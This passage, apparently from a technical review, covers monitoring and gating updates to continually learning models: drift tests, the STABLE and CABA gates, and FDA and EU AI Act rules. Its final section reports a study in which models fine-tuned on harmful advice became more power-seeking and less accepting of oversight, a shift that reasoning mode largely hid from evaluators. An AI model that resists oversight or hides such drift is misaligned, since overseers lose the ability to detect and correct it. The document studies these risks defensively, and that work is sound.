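- "BAC" requires it to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points to 0.2.
- "BABR" makes the same comparisons, but allows more risk after a version has proved better than the previous benchmark.

In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each step. Every step was acceptable, but any two in a row made the classifier worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between ten of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average final specificity over 50 runs. Final sensitivity was within half a point of final specificity in every case.

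| Rule | Steady decline | Rise, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of steady decline, Reset approved about ten versions, and performance fell by almost seven points. Baseline stopped the decline but did badly in the other simulation, because once the classifier had become much better than the original, it could lose most of that gain and still pass. Comparing with θ₀ protects the quality that the evaluators approved, but not later improvements.

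Requiring each update to be acceptable against every approved version prevented both failures but slowed improvement somewhat. When the proposals improved quickly, specificity averaged 75.3% over the run under BAC and 77.0% under Reset, compared with 79.0% when every update was approved automatically. All three finished at about 80%.

These results depend on the patient population staying the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing with time, BAC averaged 68.7%, worse than the 71.1% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes an alternative for such conditions. The software gives more weight to approval strategies that have worked well on recent patients, and it can decline to make a prediction in exchange for a fixed penalty. If the population changes gradually, the average loss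 stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin. A fixed validation set avoids this problem only because its inputs don't change with the population.

### Replacing the reference

A model that keeps improving will eventually differ so much from θ₀ that the comparison is no longer very useful. The developer can then run the full safety tests again and make the new version the reference. But if the developer does this repeatedly, the reference can drift.

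Lonkar therefore requires a "bridge test" between the old reference and its replacement. If the replacement may be worse by at most ρ on a protected capability, and later versions may fall at most ε below the current reference, the total loss after K replacements is at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K

If ε is two percentage points and ρ is one, five replacements allow a loss of up to seven points. These quantities can be added because, unlike KL divergence, they are differences between average scores. They must all use the same measure and the same population of test cases, and the seven-point bound holds only if every test it relies on gave a correct result.

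### False alarms add up as well

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate works well for one comparison. Over 100 independent comparisons in which nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

and the developer should expect about five. In practice, tests that share prompts or stored answers are not independent, which usually lowers the figure but doesn't remove the problem. For a rule that approves an update only when a test shows it to be safe, the corresponding error is approving a harmful update, and that too becomes likely if the developer tries often enough.

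The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the overall limit at 5% across 100 tests, each test must use a significance level of 0.05%. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But real changes become harder to detect. The earlier example's fall of 15 refusals in 1,000 had a p-value of 0.016, so it would no longer be statistically significant. By Miller's formula, detecting a three-point change would take about 2,300 prompts instead of 969.

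A developer who doesn't know how many updates there will be can give each test a smaller share of α than the last. Lonkar makes the share for test j proportional to 1/j². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, test j can use a level of 6α/(π²j²), and the total never exceeds α however many tests there are. With α = 5%, the level is 3% for the first test and 0.0003% for the hundredth. Under the Hoeffding bound that Lonkar uses, the hundredth test needs about 3.6 times as many examples as the first.

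The full procedure divides these shares further, among several measures and a check on the evaluator. In a simulation with ten proposed updates per run and an accurate evaluator, it accepted no harmful updates in 3,000 runs. With 5,000 examples per check, it accepted only 52.6% of the beneficial updates, although each improved the score by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20,000 examples per check, it accepted all of them.

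Under Feng and colleagues' BAC rule, each test uses part of the error budget, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the 15-point window. The rule can therefore keep approving updates indefinitely, but it limits errors only within each window, not over the lifetime of the product.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) argues that simple corrections are too cautious because they ignore the connection between successive measurements. Heinrichs instead smooths the measurements over time and calculates how far random variation could push the largest deviation over the whole monitoring period. The alarm sounds only when the deviation from the baseline exceeds that margin plus a tolerance chosen in advance, such as one point of accuracy. The guarantee is approximate and becomes accurate with more measurements.

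### Tests that allow constant checking

Some monitors check the results after every new answer and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. An ordinary test assumes a fixed sample size, so stopping this way raises its false-alarm rate. An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm rate within its set limit no matter how often the developer checks or when they stop.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes such a test as a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can never go into debt. If the claim is true, no bet is profitable on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

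In the refusal example, 27 prompts changed to compliance and 12 to refusal. The gambler treats each change as a coin toss, as McNemar's test does, and can stake 40% of the current wealth on every change being towards compliance, which multiplies the wealth by 1.4 after a win and 0.6 after a loss. After all 39 changes it is

1.4²⁷ × 0.6¹² ≈ 19

which is just short of an alarm, although McNemar's test found the same result significant. One more change to compliance would take the wealth to 27. This is the price of being allowed to look at any time: the test needs somewhat more evidence than one with a fixed sample size. The same wealth can carry over from one update to the next, so a single error limit covers the whole deployment, provided each bet uses newly sampled answers. Reusing the prompts while also choosing updates by their results raises a separate problem of overfitting.

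*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on a fixed set of inputs. The task was to detect whether an AI judge that scores a product's answers had changed. The monitor stored 200 items with human ratings and had the current judge score one of them after every five new answers. Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers on each of two datasets, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries.

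A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams. The betting test raised false alarms on 3%, within its limit of 10%. It also detected a real switch to a newer version of the judge in 97% of the chatbot streams and 83% of the summary streams. A classical change detector that Li had tuned to limit false alarms detected the switch in 8% and 40%.

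On the chatbot data, the alarm's median delay was 120 answers after a large artificial change, 370 after an instruction to grade more strictly, and 498 after the version switch, which changed the scores by only a few hundredths. When the monitor had only 50 stored items and checked one after every 20 answers, it detected the version switch in 7% of the streams.

A long quiet period can delay the alarm further. With the fixed stake above, 100 changes split evenly between the two directions would shrink the wealth to about 0.00016. If refusals then began to fall at the rate in the example, the alarm would take roughly 150 further changed prompts instead of about 40. Smaller or adaptive stakes reduce this loss. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes another solution, which combines many betting tests that start at different times. A test that starts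 shortly before the model changes has lost little by then, but it holds only a small share of the combined wealth, so it has to win more than a single test that happened to start at the right moment.

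## When should an update be accepted, scaled back or undone?

Someone has to decide beforehand what to do if the measured divergence passes a limit. The possible responses range from recording the divergence to taking the updated model out of service.

### From a measurement to a response

In roughly rising order of cost, a developer can:

- Log the divergence of every update, so that if something goes wrong later, someone can trace it to the update that started it.
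- Alert an engineer, who reads the answers that changed most.
- Run the fuller safety tests again, either holding the update back in the meantime or leaving it in service.
- Scale the update back by applying only part of the change to the parameters.
- Reject the update and keep the previous version.
- Roll back to an earlier version if the update is already in service.

Each response to an update can have its own limit. A developer might log every update, alert an engineer when the mean divergence on malware prompts passes 0.01 nats, and hold the update for testing at 0.05. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a hold than for an alert, because a false alarm that triggers a hold delays an improvement for every user, while one that triggers only an alert takes a few minutes to read. The exception is when the possible harm is so serious that a needless delay would do less damage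 than releasing a bad update.

Rolling back restores only the old parameters. Users keep the code or advice they have already received, and the model loses anything useful it has learned since. Rolling back also doesn't remove the cause, so if users go on rewarding the same bad habit, the restored model will probably learn it again. When Composer began to avoid risky edits, Cursor's engineers had to change the reward.

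Releasing an update in stages makes a rollback less disruptive because fewer people depend on the new version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes staged release for self-driving cars. A new version first drives on a closed course, then runs in shadow mode, alongside the live system but without controlling anything, and then drives under limited conditions. Criteria set beforehand trigger a rollback automatically.

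Logging and alerting don't affect how the model learns. Stronger responses, such as scaling back or undoing an update, leave the learning rule unchanged but change the parameters from which the next update starts. Suppose a learning rule always moves a parameter halfway towards 10. Starting from 0, the first update moves it to 5, and if the developer accepts that, the next moves it to 7.5. If a gate cuts the first move to 2, the next update moves the parameter to 6 instead. When a model learns from its users, the gate also affects the training data, because users react to whichever version is in service. The comparison is then part of the learning process, and its mistakes can affect every later version.

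### STABLE: a limit on each edit

STABLE, which Hoy and Celik published in October 2025, is a gate for language models that learn new facts one edit at a time. It builds on SEAL, a framework in which a model proposes its own edits. Each edit takes the form of a LoRA adapter, the small set of added parameters described earlier. The gate then works as follows:

1. The software applies the adapter and computes a score on a set of check questions. The developer chooses one of three scores: the drop in accuracy, the increase in bits per token, or reverse KL.
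2. If the score is within the limit ε, the software merges the whole adapter into the model.
3. If not, it multiplies the adapter by a factor α and looks for the largest α between 0.1 and 1 that brings the score within the limit. It does this by binary search, which tests a value in the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. The experiments allowed five tests per edit.
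4. If no α in that range works, the software discards the edit.

Hoy and Celik tested the gate on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. In each of 12 runs, they made eight edits, one for each of eight randomly chosen passages with questions about them. Once the model had learned a passage, they added that passage's questions to the check. The first edit was therefore checked against no questions, the second against questions about one passage, and the eighth against questions about seven, so the early decisions rested on very little evidence. The check also covered only what the model had learned during the run, so an edit that damaged its arithmetic or its refusals could have passed.

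They evaluated each score with two different limits. The table gives average accuracy over the eight items for the original model and the model after all eight edits. KL is from the original model to the final one, in bits per token. The last column counts the 84 decisions from the second edit onwards.

| Score and limit | Accuracy before and after | Total KL | Accepted, scaled, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
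| Accuracy drop, 7% | 33.5% to 38.5% | 1.39 | 43, 41, 0 |
| Accuracy drop, 10% | 33.7% to 37.8% | 1.46 | 51, 33, 0 |
| Bits increase, 0.08 | 32.2% to 34.9% | 1.35 | 34, 50, 0 |
| Bits increase, 0.06 | 33.3% to 35.1% | 1.84 | 23, 59, 2 |
| KL, 0.7 bits | 32.6% to 34.5% | 1.56 | 60, 15, 9 |
| KL, 0.5 bits | 32.0% to 29.5% | 1.46 | 42, 25, 17 |

The gate based on accuracy did best. The paper reports its gain as 0.397, or 40%, but that is the sum of eight changes in accuracy, which average five points. The main text also shows only the better of the two evaluations for each score, with the rest in an appendix. The KL gate benefits most from this selection. Its better result is a gain of about two points, but with the stricter limit the model ended up less accurate than if it had learned nothing.

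The accuracy gate at 10% and the KL gate at 0.5 bits had almost the same total KL (1.457 and 1.458), but accuracy rose by four points with the accuracy gate and fell by two and a half with the KL gate. This is probably because the accuracy score penalises only the loss of right answers, whereas KL also counts the changes that come with learning something new. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

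The differences between gates may be partly due to chance. The original model's accuracy varied from 32.0% to 33.7% across rows, though it should have been constant if the questions were the same. More importantly, the tables include no run in which the software merged every edit in full. Hoy and Celik conclude that gating reduces forgetting, but without that control we can't tell from the results whether the gate prevented any forgetting, or how much.

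They also left extreme values out of their KL averages. These mostly came from single tokens that had almost no probability under the reference model but were much more likely under the edited one. Leaving them out makes the average more stable, but someone monitoring safety would want to read the answers that produced them.

### CABA: a limit on the most affected input

Ariq and Shahid proposed a gate called Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation (CABA) in October 2026. It differs from STABLE mainly in that it keeps its check inputs out of training and evaluates an update by the input where behaviour changes most.

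When new data arrives, the developer first sets part of it aside. Any learning method can then use the rest to produce a candidate set of parameters, θ̂. The gate considers mixtures of the current parameters and the candidate,

θ(α) = (1 − α)θₜ₋₁ + αθ̂

for α = 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. For each mixture it computes the forward KL from the current model on every stored input and takes the maximum. It then adopts the largest α for which this maximum is within the budget ε. If only α = 0 qualifies, the current model stays as it is. After the decision, the inputs set aside from the new data join the store for use with later updates.

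Take the earlier malware request and suppose that a candidate would lower the chance of refusal from 0.98 to 0.80. The forward KL is 0.153 nats, about three times the budget of 0.05. If the log-odds of refusal change in proportion to α, the results near the limit are:

| α | Chance of refusal | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.933 | 0.024 nats |
| 0.65 | 0.906 | 0.046 nats |
| 0.70 | 0.895 | 0.056 nats |
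| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.153 nats |

The gate would adopt α = 0.65. The model would comply with the request 9.4% of the time instead of 2%, and the next update would start from that model. Scaling back limits the damage from one update, but it doesn't preserve the old behaviour, and the damage can accumulate over many updates.

CABA tests all 20 nonzero values of α, which takes more computation than a binary search. A binary search assumes that a smaller α never gives a larger divergence. For a linear layer, Ariq and Shahid prove that this is true. If uᵢ is the old score for output i, pᵢ its old probability and Δᵢ the change in its score, the forward KL at α is

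K(α) = ln Σ exp(uᵢ + αΔᵢ) − ln Σ exp(uᵢ) − α Σ pᵢΔᵢ

K has zero slope at α = 0, and its second derivative is the variance of Δ under the new probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so K never falls as α increases. This proof doesn't extend to LoRA adapters in general, because they change layers deep inside the network. STABLE's binary search could therefore miss the largest acceptable α for an adapter.

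A developer can also mix the outputs of the two models instead of their parameters, sending each request to the candidate with probability α and otherwise to the current model. Forward KL is then at most −ln(1 − α), however bad the candidate is. Under a budget of 0.05 nats, a developer could always send 4.9% of requests to a new model. As in a staged release, the drawback is that the few users who reach the new model get the full change. Ariq and Shahid mention this option but didn't test it.

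CABA also produces an audit record. It identifies the current, candidate and adopted models by their hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. It lists the stored inputs, the budget, the values of α tested, the chosen α, the largest divergence and the input that produced it. Ariq and Shahid also recommend recording failures, such as rejected updates and errors in the evaluator. An auditor can then check whether the developer followed the declared rule and whether they quietly dropped an inconvenient input from the store.

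In the proposed deployment, the service that trains candidates has no information about which inputs the gate uses. The live system switches to the new parameters only after a separate evaluator has run the comparison and signed the record.

### What the gate cost in a small experiment

Ariq and Shahid tried CABA with a linear classifier that recognised six activities from smartphone motion sensor measurements, each with 561 features. Data arrived from five groups of people in turn, and each group added at most 256 inputs to the store. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

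They measured forgetting as the drop from the classifier's best accuracy on each group to its final accuracy, averaged over the five groups.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| Retrain on stored examples as well | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
| CABA, budget 0.05 nats | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
| CABA, budget 0.02 nats | 86.17% | 0.02 points |
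| Freeze after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

Learning from all five groups without a gate raised accuracy by 8.6 points over the frozen classifier. With the 0.05 budget, CABA kept 4.1 of those points. The gate reduced forgetting by one point but lowered final accuracy by about 4.6 points. Final accuracy covers all five groups, so it already accounts for forgetting, and the classifier without a gate was still better overall. Retraining on stored examples also gave better accuracy than CABA.

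That trade-off may still be worthwhile when the behaviour at risk matters more than the improvement. If a model stops refusing a request it used to refuse, for example, the harm could outweigh a gain of several points in accuracy. But this experiment included no such behaviour, and a system that never learns can score perfectly on forgetting, as the frozen classifier did. Ariq and Shahid present the result as an illustration of the trade-off and don't claim that CABA outperforms other methods.

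They also did not compare CABA with STABLE. They suggest first testing the same candidate with no gate, with a STABLE-style gate and with CABA, using the same starting model and check inputs. Researchers would then run whole sequences of updates, in which each gate leads to different later candidates. Without the first step, it would be hard to tell whether a gate had made better decisions or had just received better candidates.

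### Blocking a correction

Both experiments show that a limit on change can block improvements. The objection is more serious when the old behaviour was harmful. Suppose the safety tests missed a prompt to which the validated model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine 90% of the time. Someone discovers the mistake, and a new update cuts this to 1%. The forward KL on that prompt is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.01) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.99) ≈ 3.82 nats

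which is 76 times the 0.05 budget. If the log-odds again change in proportion to α, CABA would adopt only a tenth of the correction. The model would still recommend the dangerous dose 82% of the time. A series of updates might complete the repair, with patients at risk in the meantime.

A divergence doesn't show whether a change is a repair or a fault, because it contains no information about which answer is right. STABLE's accuracy score depends on right answers, which someone must supply, and it counts an improvement as no change. This correction would therefore be accepted if the right dose was on file. Hoy and Celik acknowledge that their gate can reject useful edits, and suggest limits that vary with the importance of the task.

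Ariq and Shahid reply that a deployment should require each update to meet two conditions, which they call keys. The update must stay within the divergence budget and pass a separate test of usefulness on the current task. The usefulness test should use fresh data and apply to the scaled-back version, since a correction reduced to a tenth of its size may not fix anything. The usefulness test prevents a developer from mistaking a stable model for a good one. However, the dosage correction would still be blocked, because adding a second required condition can only lead to more rejections.

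For that case they allow explicit exceptions, which a person must authorise. The developer could approve the new answer to the dosage prompt and still apply the budget to all the others. This works if the harmful behaviour is known and the exception is narrow. If nearly every useful update needs an exception, people may start approving exceptions without reading the changed answers, and the gate would then offer little protection.

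An alternative is to limit unsafe actions rather than the amount of change. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) starts from a list of situations and the actions that would be unsafe in each. It calculates a range around each parameter of a tested agent, such that any combination of values within those ranges still chooses a safe action in every listed situation. After each training step, the software moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest permitted value. The agent can switch freely between safe actions, so a change's size alone is no reason to block it.

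SafeAdapt preserved safe behaviour in two simple grid worlds, including one where an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters, did not reliably do so. SafeAdapt's guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. It also depends on a technique that gives looser estimates for deeper networks, which shrinks the permitted ranges. Someone also has to list the unsafe actions, which is feasible for holes in a grid but much harder for everything a language model might write.

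### Planned changes under US and EU rules

Regulators face a similar choice about products that change after approval. Reviewing every update would leave manufacturers little reason to improve their software, but an approval that covered any later change would mean very little. The United States and the European Union both allow some changes without a new review if the manufacturer described them in advance.

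In December 2022, the US Congress changed the law on medical devices to let manufacturers have planned changes approved in advance. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time.

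Under the December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance, the manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria before testing and keep the test data separate from the training data. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which can reveal both slow decline and sudden faults. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

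The recommendations aren't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can have legal consequences, including seizure of the product. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

The 2024 edition also covers devices that update automatically. The agency will consider plans for them, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for the updates. A maximum divergence on a validation set could be one boundary. That limit couldn't replace the required tests, because the agency's criteria concern how well the device performs, and a device can perform badly while staying close to its earlier behaviour.

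Language models may need different rules. In August 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). The discussion paper creates no new requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but the agency intends to follow it with formal guidance.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes some uses in medicine, employment and policing. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first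 assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes. If another change may affect whether the system complies with the Act, or if its intended purpose changes, the law treats it as a new system. The purpose can change without any learning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that a system can become high-risk because someone starts using it in a high-risk area. Comparing θ₀ with θₜ wouldn't detect this, since the parameters may be identical.

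Developers can determine a change in advance fairly easily when they choose the training data and know what the update is for. For example, a hospital might retrain a scanner's software every year on new images of the same kind. This is much harder when a model learns from whatever its users say. In the hypothetical example from the beginning, CodeBot's developers could have planned for it to learn new programming libraries, but nobody planned for it to refuse less. They could still have set a limit on how much its refusals might change and stated what would happen if the model passed that limit. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether such a limit would be enough to make the changes "pre-determined".

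### Drift bounds

Barez proposes drift bounds in an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model that moved too far from its evaluated state would automatically trigger a new evaluation, which comes closer to making the comparison itself a rule.

Unlike CABA's budget, such a bound wouldn't reject an update just for being different. The dosage correction would trigger a new evaluation, and the evaluators could approve it. The bound would also apply to changes that nobody had planned. Barez points out that a model that learns continuously has no natural point at which it becomes a new model, whether after a million interactions or ten million. A drift bound would supply one, based on the model's behaviour instead of the number of interactions.

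Barez lists three other measures. Developers could keep detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment, which would help explain a breach of the bound. They could separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. Regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous certification and see the model's behaviour in real time.

To use a drift bound, a regulator would still have to specify the reference model, the inputs, the measure of distance and the limit, and decide who runs the test. It would also have to say whether the model may stay in service during the new evaluation. The existing experiments give little guidance on where to set the limit. STABLE's looser KL limit is 0.7 bits (about 0.49 nats) and CABA's is 0.05 nats, but the two gates compute KL differently, so these numbers aren't comparable. Neither experiment measured how much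 harm a model might do at its limit.

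## Does a measured difference predict lost skills or lost safety?

To choose a sensible limit on divergence, a developer needs to know how much worse a model is likely to be at that limit. In some experiments, the models whose outputs had changed most had also lost the most skill. But the relationship varies between models, tasks and sets of inputs, and there is less evidence about safety.

### Drift and accuracy in three small models

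Paula and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles the comparison with θ₀. They trained Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion, on three tasks in turn. The models learned first to judge whether a central bank's statement favoured higher interest rates, lower rates or neither, then to answer school science questions, and finally to solve arithmetic problems. After each task, the researchers tested every model on all three. They also measured reverse KL from the original model on a fixed reference set not used in training.

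The table gives averages over three runs. The figures for the original models follow from the gains that the paper reports.

| Model | Latest task | Accuracy on that task | Average over all three | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None (original) | – | 40.4% | 0 |
| Gemma | Central banks | 54.7% | 52.2% | 3.0 nats |
| Gemma | Science | 66.3% | 43.8% | 3.7 nats |
| Gemma | Arithmetic | 13.6% | 32.0% | 8.0 nats |
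| Qwen | None (original) | – | 38.0% | 0 |
| Qwen | Central banks | 53.3% | 52.4% | 0.5 nats |
| Qwen | Science | 80.0% | 61.0% | 0.4 nats |
| Qwen | Arithmetic | 37.9% | 59.1% | 3.3 nats |
| Llama | None (original) | – | 42.5% | 0 |
| Llama | Central banks | 53.0% | 53.7% | 0.5 nats |
| Llama | Science | 78.7% | 57.8% | 0.7 nats |
| Llama | Arithmetic | 24.3% | 48.5% | 3.8 nats |

During the science training, Gemma's science score rose slightly, to 66.3%, while its accuracy on central-bank statements fell by 23.7 points. A developer who tested only the newest skill would have missed that drop.

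KL would have been an ambiguous warning of lost accuracy. Gemma's KL was already 3.0 nats after the first task, when its average accuracy was highest, and rose by only 0.7 nats while that average fell by more than eight points. Qwen's KL rose by 2.9 nats when it learned arithmetic, but its average accuracy fell by only two points. A limit of 3.2 nats would have stopped Gemma after the science task, but it would also have ruled out Qwen's final version, which was 21 points more accurate than the original.

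Overall, versions with higher KL still tended to have lower average accuracy, as expected. The researchers repeated the experiment with the tasks in reverse order, giving 18 trained versions in total. Across all 18, the correlation between KL and average accuracy was −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reverse order, which could easily be chance with nine versions. Without Gemma's final version, the original-order correlation weakens to −0.57.

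Paula and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for describing drift but doesn't predict performance in every setting, and that it needs more validation before developers use it to trigger interventions. In the STABLE experiments, two gates produced almost the same total KL, but accuracy rose with one and fell with the other.

### Forgetting and the choice of inputs

Shenfeld and colleagues found the much closer relationship described earlier, in which KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a small network. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. For the language models, they measured forgetting as lost accuracy on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. When both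 methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and a smaller KL.

The small network allowed a more thorough test. It first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so networks with very different output distributions could be equally accurate. Over hundreds of runs, reverse KL predicted the loss of clothing recognition almost as well as forward KL did, accounting for 93% of the variation. Total variation distance accounted for 80%, and no measure of changes in the weights or activations accounted for more than 58%.

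The researchers then checked whether reducing KL would also reduce forgetting. They calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL, and trained the network on them. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that KL affects forgetting whichever training method is used, at least in a network this small.

However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on inputs from the new task, because a large model has too many old tasks to list. Their result therefore doesn't directly show how well a comparison on a validation set of old inputs would predict forgetting. None of the six benchmarks tested refusals. The researchers also say they don't know why a large KL on the new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

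Some later work relies on the relationship. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, assumes it in a mathematical argument about forgetting. Other studies have found limits to it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that output KL alone does not fully predict forgetting. In that study, on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to answer science questions, supervised fine-tuning also damaged the internal circuits behind existing skills more than reinforcement learning did.

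Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the datasets they used to measure forgetting covered safety. Reinforcement learning without a penalty on KL from the original model worked about as well as with one, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute the advantage instead to training on the model's own outputs. This is compatible with the view of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also trained without a penalty and argue that learning from its own outputs keeps a model close to the original.

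*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges this more directly. The researchers trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting here too. A penalty on KL did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. The researchers suspect that some earlier experiments understated forgetting because they used old datasets that the models might already have seen.

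Luo and colleagues blame the choice of inputs. Their penalty, like the measurements of Shenfeld and colleagues, used inputs from the task the model was learning at the time. If a model is learning to read financial charts, its outputs on charts are weak evidence about its answers to medical questions. KL on the new task can stand in for KL on the old one only if the tasks are similar enough.

For the old task, they prove a limit on the loss, which has the same form as Ariq and Shahid's bound for agents:

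|change in average reward| ≤ B√(Hκ/2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and κ is the average forward KL per token. The developer measures κ on the old model's answers to inputs from the old task. This is the same calculation as comparing the model with θ₀ using the validated model's answers as the fixed text. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, a κ of 0.0001 nats limits the change to 0.1. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because the reward can't change by more than that anyway.

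The theory therefore supports measuring KL on a fixed set of old inputs, but KL on new-task inputs matches measured forgetting most closely. A developer who has both kinds of input can measure KL on each. If KL is large on the new task but small on the validation set, it would be sensible to check whether the set covers enough of the old behaviour.

### Safety changes that the answers did not show

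Most of these experiments measured lost skills. Kaplan's October 2026 study of drift looked at safety by training models on known amounts of harmful advice and measuring how their answers changed. It used Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly.

Each model was fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions with answers. For some models all the answers were correct, and for others between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful. The main comparison was between each model trained on harmful answers and the one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

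Kaplan then asked three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. There were 30 questions, each in six paraphrases.
- Oversight: whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. This set also had 30 questions in six paraphrases.
- Harmful requests: whether the model refuses. This set had 35 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

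Another language model sorted the answers into categories, such as taking the extra resources, declining them or hedging. Kaplan counted only the clearly safe category as aligned, so the measured difference was a change in the share of aligned answers, not a KL divergence.

For the null comparison, every version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed by 0.6 percentage points on average across 40 versions and settings. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. As in Kaplan's study of output quality, the judge contributed little of the noise.

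The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time depended on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen gave aligned answers to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. For Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, because there were so few of them.

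The table shows the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers. The last column is an internal measurement of power-seeking in Qwen, made with the published code of Nghiem and colleagues. It is the shift in the model's activations as a percentage of the shift after fully harmful training.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Internal reading, Qwen |
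|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | −18.6 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | −26.5 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | −30.6 points | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. At 75%, the data ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. But when Kaplan switched reasoning off and kept the same parameters, the model's share of aligned answers was 30 points lower. On medical questions it had not seen in training, the 75% version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

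Even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% version, aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning but by only 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, though that result is less certain.

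As far as Kaplan could tell, the model was not planning harm and then hiding it, because misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in less than 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without it. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan recommends testing such models with reasoning both on and off, since operators often shorten it or switch it off to save time and money.

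This means that a small difference from θ₀ holds only for the settings used in the test. A developer who plans to offer a faster mode without reasoning also has to run both the validated and the updated model in that mode.

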